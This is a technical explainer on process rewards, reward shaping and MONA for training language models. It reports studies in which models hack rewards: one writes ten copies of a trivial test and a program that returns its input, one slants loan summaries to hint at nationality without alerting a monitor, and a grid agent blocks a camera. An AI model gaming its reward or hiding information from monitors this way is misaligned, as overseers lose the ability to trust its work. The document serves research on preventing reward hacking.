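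The original tests did not reveal this because their advice was good. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a 2-by-2 grid, giving a bonus for every move away from the goal. The converted bonus kept the agent from settling on the best route, even with more exploration. Adding back the current potential Φₜ fixed this, but when the advice was good, it made learning slower than with no bonus. For example, suppose Φ for a good action was −0.5 when the agent received its bonuses, which raised the action's value by 0.5. If Φ has since fallen to −0.8, adding it back leaves the action's value 0.3 lower than with no advice.

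### Fading the bonus to zero

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from R only and Φ from −F separately, then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. After that, the advice has no influence, so the optimal policy is preserved whatever F was. In tests, PIES found the best route in the 2-by-2 grid despite the bad advice, and sped up learning with good advice in the larger grid and in a pole-balancing task.

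The designer still has to choose C. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues used C = 5 for the bad advice and C = 50 for the good advice, after trying several values for each. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C in advance.

Fading a step reward during policy-gradient training is a riskier version of the same idea. A PIES agent keeps separate values for the real reward, and the advice affects those values only by changing which actions the agent tries. A language model keeps no such values, so the step reward has already changed the policy by the time it fades to zero, and later updates have to undo any damage.

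### Repaying the bonus

In 2024, Forbes and colleagues took a different approach and made the agent give the bonus back. They were working with exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent receives F as usual until the last step, where it repays everything it has collected:

F′ at the last step = −(F₁ + … + F_{N−1}) when γ = 1.

With discounting, each repaid amount grows by a factor of 1/γ for every step since the agent received it, so the total bonus is zero for every answer.

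Forbes and colleagues later generalised this to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when to repay. A matching function specifies what share of the bonus from one step the agent repays at another. The method preserves the optimal policies under three conditions:

- the agent repays every bonus exactly once in total
- it never repays a bonus before receiving it
- no bonus depends on later actions

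The proof is simple when γ = 1. From any step onward, each later bonus cancels against its own repayment, so the total is minus the unrepaid part of the earlier bonuses, which the current action can't change. Forbes and colleagues also show the converse, that any potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies by their criterion can be written as a GRM reward.

The table shows two versions for the sample answers, with γ = 1.

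| Answer | PRM scores | Repaid at the end | Repaid one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (short, correct) | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| P (padded, correct) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, −2.6 | 0.8, 0.1, 0, −0.9 |
| W (long, wrong) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −4.4 | 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, −0.9 |

Repaying after one step is ordinary shaping, with the latest score as the potential and 0 for the prompt and for finished answers.

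Like any exact shaping, the repaid bonus has no effect in plain GRPO and acts only as a baseline under reward-to-go credit. That baseline probably makes the updates noisier, because it is unrelated to the chance of success. After four steps of W, for example, the model has collected 3.5, so the remaining bonuses total −3.5 however it continues.

The bonus can help only while the agent hasn't yet connected it with the later repayment. Forbes and colleagues place the repayment at the very end for this reason. They write that this makes it hard for the agent to discover that the bonus is worthless, so the agent follows the bonus early in training and ignores it later.

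They tested the idea in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for entering a state was 0.025 divided by the number of visits so far in that episode, and γ was 0.995. "Centred" versions subtract a running average of past bonuses from the bonus at every step except the last. Each row is one run of 10 million steps.

| Reward | Steps until convergence | Episode length afterwards |
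|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | never | 634.8 |
| Plain exploration bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | never | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, centred | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, centred | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step, centred | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

Without centring, the agent receives only positive bonuses until one large penalty at the end of the episode, so at first it learns to avoid reaching the end, where the goal is. When training stopped, the centred version that cancels the accumulated bonuses at the end still took about 14 more steps per episode than the best versions, although all of them have the same optimal policy.

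Cancelling a bonus with a later penalty also breaks down in long episodes with discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a penalty of about 23,000 to cancel 1,000 steps later. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested this method in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where points are rare, and the agent never scored. Text generation at γ = 1 does not have this problem.

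### Correcting only the harmful part

The same 2025 paper introduced ADOPS, which lets the total bonus differ between actions and adjusts a bonus only when it would reverse a choice. The agent uses two critics, one for the real reward and one for the bonus, to estimate how each action compares with its current policy.

- If an action is worse than the current policy on the real reward, but the bonus makes it look at least as good, the method lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse.
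- If an action is at least as good on the real reward, but the bonus makes it look worse, the method raises the bonus until the two are equal.

The proof assumes that training ends only at a "stable" policy, roughly one that changing a single action would not strictly improve.

Under these rules, ADOPS can't always give every right answer the same total, because it never lowers the bonus of a good action. If the current model always writes S, S totals 2.7 and P totals 4.5, so training moves the model towards P. Once the model always writes P, ADOPS raises S to 4.5 as well, so training doesn't move the model back. In both cases, the total for the wrong answer, W, stays just below the current policy's. This is weak preservation, and the model may still learn to pad.

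The paper compared these methods with a plain exploration bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. GRM did significantly worse than the plain bonus. PIES did well at first, but its performance fell quickly halfway through training, as the bonus faded, and never recovered. All three versions of ADOPS beat the earlier conversions, but only one was significantly better than the plain bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). That version introduced the corrections gradually, so its guarantee applies only at the end of training.

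### Converting process rewards

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted GRM and ADOPS to language models. Their new GRM formula subtracts the answer's own average score from every step, with γ = 1:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄,

where F̄ is the mean of the step scores in that answer. For S this gives −0.05 and 0.05. For P it gives −0.075 and then 0.025 three times. For W it gives −0.033, then 0.067 four times, and −0.233 for the weak last step.

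The new ADOPS formula needs no critics, because each step of text determines the next state and the scorer runs on finished answers. Let B* be the highest sum of step scores for any right answer to the same prompt, or 0 if that is higher. Counting from the prompt, the formula raises the sum for every right answer to B* and caps the sum for every wrong answer at 1 + B* − ε, where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.01, S and P both total 4.5 and W totals 4.49.

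The right answers now all tie and every wrong answer scores below them, so the set of optimal policies is unchanged. But W scores only 0.01 below them, which matters in training. If the group also contains a second wrong answer, with a single step scored 0.8, GRPO gives S and P advantages of 0.58, W 0.57 and the second wrong answer −1.73. The update then makes W more likely almost as strongly as it does the right answers, whereas the outcome reward would give W an advantage of −1. The method also needs B*, the highest sum of any right answer, which training can estimate only from sampled answers.

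### What the error table measures

Forbes and colleagues tested the formulas on the data behind VersaPRM, which contain about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 prompts from the multi-subject question set MMLU-Pro. Each line of reasoning is labelled 1 for good or −1 for poor, and each solution is marked right or wrong. For each prompt, they found the solutions with the highest total of outcome reward and step rewards. They compared the summed labels with their two methods and with Delta, the reward built from differences between neighbouring scores. The table gives shares of all solutions.

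| Step reward | Right, ranked best | Right, not ranked best | Wrong, ranked best | Wrong, not ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Each score minus the answer's mean | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| Adapted ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

This analysis uses fixed data, and no model was trained on any of these rewards, so the table doesn't show whether the new methods help a model reason or stop it from exploiting the scorer. The zeros in the last two rows follow from the formulas, so any dataset would produce them. The mean-subtracted scores of any answer add up to zero, so its total reward always equals its outcome reward, and the adapted ADOPS uses the outcome to set the totals.

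The other two rows do reflect the data. With summed labels, most right answers are no longer ranked best. This violates exact invariance, but in some of these cases another right answer is best, which weak preservation allows. The 3.2% of solutions that are wrong and ranked best are a more serious problem, at about 2,700 solutions, or nearly one for every two prompts.

Delta's 13.5% looks much worse, but it may partly reflect how the analysis counts. Delta's total is the first line's score plus the outcome reward. With an outcome reward of 1, a right answer with a good first line totals 2, while a wrong answer can total at most 1. A wrong answer can therefore rank first mainly when every right answer to the prompt starts with a poor line, or when the data contain no right answer. Right answers that lost to a wrong one make up at most 0.6% of the data, or about 500 solutions. They come from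 at most about 500 prompts, which at around 15 solutions each can't account for all of the roughly 11,000 wrong answers that Delta ranked best. Many of the rest probably belong to prompts where every solution is wrong, so Delta had no right answer to rank first.

### Whether training can ignore past rewards

If each answer gets one total, the mean-subtracted reward keeps the optimal policy but has no effect, since the total is always zero. It can guide training only if steps receive different credit, as they do with reward-to-go.

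But reward-to-go leaves out earlier rewards, and here, as with Delta, later steps can change them. The reward for step 1 is F₁ − F̄, and F̄ depends on every later step, so a model that writes a low-scoring step 10 raises the rewards of steps 1 to 9. Ignoring those rewards leaves out part of the effect of step 10. For a step with k steps before it, the remaining bonuses add up to

k·F̄ − (F₁ + … + F_k).

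The sum in brackets acts as a baseline because the prefix fixes it, but k·F̄ depends on what the model writes next. Training on the reward-to-go therefore favours continuations that raise the answer's average score, and this effect grows with the number of steps already written.

Suppose a model has written 20 steps with an average score of 0.8. It can finish with 20 steps that score 0.7 and lead to a right answer, or with 20 steps that score 0.9 and lead to a wrong one. The mean score over all 40 steps is 0.75 for the right answer and 0.85 for the wrong one.

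| Continuation | Outcome reward | Remaining bonuses | Reward-to-go | Total for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.7, right answer | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scores 0.9, wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The right answer has the higher total, but the credit used in the update is higher for the wrong one. The reward-to-go can also encourage padding. After the two lines that S and P share, stopping earns no further bonus, while adding P's two lines earns 0.05 because they score above the average so far.

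If training credits every step with all the bonuses, including past ones, the bonus credit is zero at every step, so the scorer has no influence. If training credits each step only with its own adjusted score, the credit for W looks sensible, since only its first step and its weak last step get negative credit. But the guarantee for totals does not cover this one-step credit.

Forbes and colleagues present the new formula as more general because it drops a condition from their 2024 proof, which required that a bonus never be subtracted before the agent receives it. Subtracting the mean breaks that condition, since the first step's reward already has part of the later scores subtracted. The 2024 proof needed the condition so that the remaining bonus would not depend on the current action at any step. The new formula ensures this only at the prompt, much as Harutyunyan and colleagues' correction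 was right only for the first action. Forbes and colleagues state that the new methods provably preserve the optimal policy, but their three-page paper doesn't include the proofs. For the mean-subtracted reward, the claim is true of whole-answer totals but not of training on reward-to-go.

The 2024 version subtracts a running average over earlier answers and adds the difference back at the end. Doing the same here would fix the timing, and the remaining bonus would then be only a baseline.

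### Fading a process reward for a video-editing agent

Fading doesn't depend on any of these cancellations, and a training experiment from October 2026 gives some evidence on how it works. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to edit film trailers with software tools. The 797 tasks came from 49 films and were of four types, from choosing shots to "Fine Cut". Fine Cut covers sound and transitions, and took the untrained model about 87 turns. Each finished edit received an outcome score between 0 and 1.

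A language model also scored every turn. Zhao and colleagues standardised each score against those for the same turn number in other attempts at the task, then added it to GRPO's outcome advantage with a weight of 0.5. The weight stayed fixed for all 50 updates in one run, while in another it stayed fixed until update 20, fell to zero by update 30 and stayed there. The table shows results on 81 tasks from films that were not in the training data.

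| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the outcome reward fell after update 30 while the process reward kept rising. The agent kept inspecting footage and often ran out of turns before handing in an edit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it overused habits that had helped early on. The standardised credit averages zero at each turn number, so, unlike summed scores, it doesn't reward extra turns in themselves. A more likely cause is that the judge rated another inspection higher than the turn that finished the task, as happened with the shopping agent that learned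 to browse instead of buying.

Fading the process reward's weight gave the best overall score, but the gain over outcome-only training came almost entirely from Fine Cut. On the other three task types, the average was 0.568 with fading and 0.559 with outcome-only training. The judge had rated 36% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as bad and 17% as good, a more even mix than in the other tasks. A single score for the whole attempt can't separate good turns from bad ones. Even the fixed weight beat outcome-only training on Fine Cut. The samples are small, with 26 Fine Cut tasks and one training run per method, and Zhao and colleagues chose the fading period after looking at the fixed-weight run.

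The outcome reward may explain why performance dropped as the exploration bonus faded in Montezuma's Revenge but not in the editing task. The untrained editing agent already earned partial scores, so the outcome reward could guide training after the process reward was gone. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent earned few points to learn from without the bonus. A reasoning model that almost never solves its training problems would also have little outcome reward to learn from.

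The process reward also kept affecting behavior after it was removed. After 20 updates on the outcome reward alone, the editing agent still made almost twice as many tool calls as the agent that had never received a process reward, and it hit a limit about 20 times as often.

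## Step rewards that are meant to change the optimum

Shaping, and the methods that convert other step rewards into a harmless form, preserve whatever behaviour scores highest under the outcome reward, even where that reward is mistaken. A developer who adds step rewards to correct those mistakes needs them to change the optimal policy.

Some mistakes in an outcome reward are ties between answers that are not equally good. A checker that reads only the final number gives 1 to the short correct answer S, to the padded answer P and to a solution that reaches the right number by an invalid argument. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, in which a simple score treats very different behaviours as equal and training then favours whichever is easiest to produce. Exact invariance keeps all these ties, but weak preservation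 allows a step reward to break them, as the Thinking Reward Model does when it ranks right answers by quality. If the step reward's weight is small enough, every wrong answer still scores below every right one.

Other mistakes are reversals, in which the worse behaviour earns more. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, with most of the reward given for passing those tests. After about 500 training steps, the model responded to a sorting problem with ten copies of one test, which used an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. An honest program that calls Python's sorting function is eight characters longer, so it earns 0.016 less under the penalty for long code. Weak preservation can't help here, because it only allows policies that are already optimal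 under the faulty reward.

### The argument for supervising process

*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, makes the general case for judging steps instead of results. Ought points out that people often trust a result because they understand how it came about. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, although nobody had seen similar telescopes succeed.

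Ought gives two reasons to train AI systems this way. First, for tasks such as forecasting decades ahead or choosing policies, outcome data are expensive or impossible to collect, but a person can still judge whether a step is sensible. Second, systems can game outcome measures, because these can't fully separate results that seem good from results that are good. A capable enough system will exploit the difference if compromising a sensor is easier than doing the task. If people choose each component because they understand its role, no part of the system is optimised against the final measure.

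The same essay concedes that training the whole system end to end can almost always do better on any single metric, though the components then lose the separate roles that made them understandable. Ought therefore expects most systems to mix step-level and outcome training. In one example, a business adviser proposes actions a person would approve in advance, and uses a predictor of long-term results only to choose among those that look equally good. This reverses weak preservation, in which the outcome decides and the step score breaks ties.

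The blog post *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea through Ought and the writer Holden Karnofsky to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and gives MONA as its newer name.

### What MONA optimises

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step to maximise its reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA chooses the step a in state s that maximises

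r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects of the task. The developer cuts each episode into one-step episodes and runs the usual policy-gradient update on them, so no credit flows back from later results.

Farquhar and colleagues call approval a kind of reward shaping, but it can't be the kind that preserves the optimal policy. An agent that ignores the future has a discount factor of 0, so the potential-based bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) becomes −Φ(s), which is the same for every available step. A potential therefore can't give such an agent foresight, but approval can, because it differs between steps and nothing cancels it later.

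The MONA optimum is also the outcome optimum when the approval of a step equals V\*(s′), the best return still available after it. In that case r_I + r_A is the optimal action value, so choosing the action with the highest value at every step is optimal for the outcome reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove this to show that MONA need not reduce performance. But V\* is the value under the reward the developer wrote down, so if that reward has a loophole, this approval also rewards the steps that prepare to exploit it. MONA protects against this when approval differs from V\* because the overseer doesn't see the loophole or doesn't want it exploited.

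The departure can also reduce performance. Suppose the overseer would succeed 60% of the time if it took over after step A and 40% of the time if it took over after step B, while the model could learn to succeed 90% of the time after B. If approval reflects the overseer's own prospects, a model trained with MONA learns to choose A, while one trained on outcomes learns to choose B. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this version of MONA still does at least as well as the overseer acting alone. They usually prefer a looser version, in which the overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the model continues, without watching what happens. Even so, they doubt that MONA could easily have produced Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to experts until the game was over. They advise against using MONA on early 2025 systems and present it as preparation for models whose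 plans people can't evaluate.

### An experiment with loan applications

Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A decision earned 1 if it matched the label and −1 otherwise. The researchers labelled every Welsh applicant "accept" and every English one "reject", and built the data so that the label agreed with the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases. They wanted decisions that ignore nationality, which can earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. A second model, the monitor, rated each summary for hints of nationality and deducted up to 1.

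These rules imply the following averages for three ways of writing summaries.

| Summary | Decision reward | Deduction | Total, which ordinary training maximises | MONA's credit for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves nationality out | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| States it when it contradicts the cash flow | 1.0 | up to 0.3 | at least 0.7 | down to −0.3 |
| Hints at it without alerting the monitor | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

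Under ordinary training, even a monitor that caught every mention would not have made the fair policy optimal. Mentioning nationality raises the outcome reward by 2, from −1 to 1, while the deduction is at most 1, so the deduction would need a weight above 2. This is the weight bound for weak preservation in reverse, since a penalty meant to change the optimum has to exceed the outcome gap.

Ordinary training produced the behavior in the third row. The model scored well above 0.4 while its average deduction stayed below 0.002. It learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants, for instance by listing information missing from the application. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, this model's reward fell sharply. The model trained with MONA on the same rewards scored about 0.4, and its decisions stayed the same when the nationality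 changed. Each method was run five times.

MONA gives zero credit to both neutral and slanted summaries, so it removes the incentive to learn the slant but doesn't penalise it. If the starting model had already slanted its summaries, the decision step could have learned to use the slant. Farquhar and colleagues accept this risk because they think a model is unlikely to find, by chance, a harmful long-term strategy that training doesn't optimise for.

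The result requires approval that doesn't depend on what actually happens. In another run, a frozen model made the decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval. The trained model soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would use nationality. Math-Shepherd's step labels therefore can't serve as approval, and by the same reasoning neither can SHAPE's forced early answers, since both depend on whether a model reaches the right answer. Measured chances of success make good potentials for shaping, but using them as approval reintroduces the outcome reward.

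### The step score is a proxy too

Hounwanou and colleagues argue that any reinforcement-learning system that uses feedback from a language model should either put that feedback in potential-based form or justify not doing so, since a wrong potential can only slow learning.

Training results support their caution. Models have exploited summed, averaged and worst-step scores, sometimes within 100 training steps. MONA doesn't prevent this when a model can exploit the reward in a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. A step that merely looks convincing also earns full approval.

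In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that two rewards that are unhackable across all policies must rank those policies in the same order, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return.

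The proof is short for text generation, where choosing at random between two policies is itself a policy. Suppose neither reward is constant and the pair is unhackable. Among the policies that maximise the first reward, one with the highest return under the second must also maximise the second. Any policy with a higher return under the second reward would have a lower return under the first, which would make the pair hackable. So some best policy maximises both rewards and, by the same argument, some worst policy minimises both.

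Let π_λ follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. Its return under each reward increases linearly with λ. Any policy π therefore has the same return as some π_α under the first reward and some π_β under the second. If α were smaller than β, any π_λ with α < λ < β would have a higher return than π under the first reward and a lower return under the second, which is a reversal. If α were larger than β, the opposite reversal would occur. So α = β for every policy, and both rewards rank policies by α.

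Even the deduction of 0.01 per step is hackable relative to the outcome reward. A model that always writes P has a return of 1 without the deduction and 0.96 with it. A model that writes S 99% of the time and the wrong answer, W, 1% of the time has a return of 0.99 without the deduction and about 0.97 with it. The deduction therefore gives the less accurate model the higher return, although the best policy under it is still always right.

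However, the theorem doesn't show that invariance is better. If the real goal is sound reasoning, a right-or-wrong outcome reward is itself a hackable proxy, and a step reward that preserves the outcome ranking also preserves every case where the outcome reward ranks a policy above one that reasons more soundly.

Skalse and colleagues also show that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically. In their example, a robot may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom never reverses the order of two plans, but one that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't make such a proxy possible, since those sets are still infinite and contain small variations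 in every direction. They conclude that developers should limit the available policies or the amount of optimisation. They also call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking.

A looser standard compares the trained model with the model it started from. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that a base policy produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. The 0.01 deduction passes this test, but the summed PRM scores would fail it because the policy that maximises them always writes W, while the reference policy in the worked example is right 70% of the time.

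### Which reward is more trustworthy

People who want to keep the outcome-optimal policy usually have in mind a checker that makes few mistakes, as in mathematics with known answers, while those who want to change it are thinking of tasks where the check is incomplete or the model can influence it.

A developer can settle this for a given training run by having independent graders decide which reward is correct on answers where the two disagree, namely right answers with low step scores and wrong answers with high ones. The grading has to be careful. In the study by Uesato and colleagues, the estimated share of right answers with flawed reasoning varied more than tenfold depending on how many raters had to find an error. The sample should come from the model in training, because a scorer that is accurate on the starting model's answers may not be accurate once the model has been trained to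 score well on it.

If the outcome reward mostly fails by accepting flawed solutions alongside sound ones, a step reward with a small weight is enough. If it often scores the worse answer higher, no step reward that preserves its optimum will help. Comparing the outcome reward with results on held-out, high-quality tests can reveal such reversals. In the programming experiment, the model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward than the ordinarily trained model but did better on held-out tests of this kind, over ten runs each.

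### How long and how hard training optimises

The two positions can both be right at different stages of one run. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a common pattern in which a learned reward and true quality rise together at first, then quality falls while the reward keeps rising. Zhao and colleagues' video-editing agent showed this pattern, with quality falling after update 30 while its process reward kept improving.

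Scoring every checkpoint independently of the training reward can reveal reversals, as Skalse and colleagues define them, among the policies the run visited. A reversal occurs when the training reward rises between two checkpoints and the independent score falls. Wang and colleagues automated a crude version of this check for reward functions that language models write for grid worlds. Their rule flags a short trial run if the average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 while fewer than 20% of attempts succeed. They describe it as a heuristic, and it gave false alarms on simulated running and hopping tasks, which have no clear success signal.

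A developer can also vary optimisation pressure directly by changing how far back credit flows. Farquhar and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode after the first box unless the agent has blocked its view with the other box. As they lengthened the horizon over which the agent optimised, it went from failing the task to pushing in one box, as intended, and then to blocking the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed at all. Training at several horizons and comparing independent scores would show where the useful range ends. However, scores need not change smoothly with the horizon. In an example they constructed, looking two steps ahead instead of one changes the agent's reward from 91 to −91.

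### What the step judge can detect

Approval is only useful if the judge can distinguish good steps from bad ones with the information it has. The scorer that Cheng and colleagues used couldn't detect when a solution was about to stop. The survey reports that PRMs give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. It also reports that models learn to write "convincing but disconnected" steps, which the judge accepts although the final answer doesn't depend on them.

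Developers can test a judge before training by planting known errors in sound solutions and recording how often the score drops at the step with the error. They can also reword or lengthen steps without changing their content and record how often the score changes when it should not. They need to repeat both tests during training, using the model's own text.

Neither test is designed to catch problems like the slanted loan summaries, whose overall tone conveyed nationality. Changing one fact that the model is supposed to ignore, and checking whether its decisions change, caught them. Farquhar and colleagues also passed the summaries to a frozen model and measured how much reward was lost, as a sign of coordination between the two steps. This was less useful for catching the slanted summaries, because the loss was about 50% for the MONA model and ended up similar for the model that used nationality.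 Neutral summaries leave the real decision to the second step, so a frozen model does poorly with them too.

The planted errors can also help set the step size. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, so the developer can lengthen the steps until the overseer starts to catch a smaller share of the errors. A whole solution written in one turn may be too long, and treating it as one step would make MONA the same as ordinary training on that solution.
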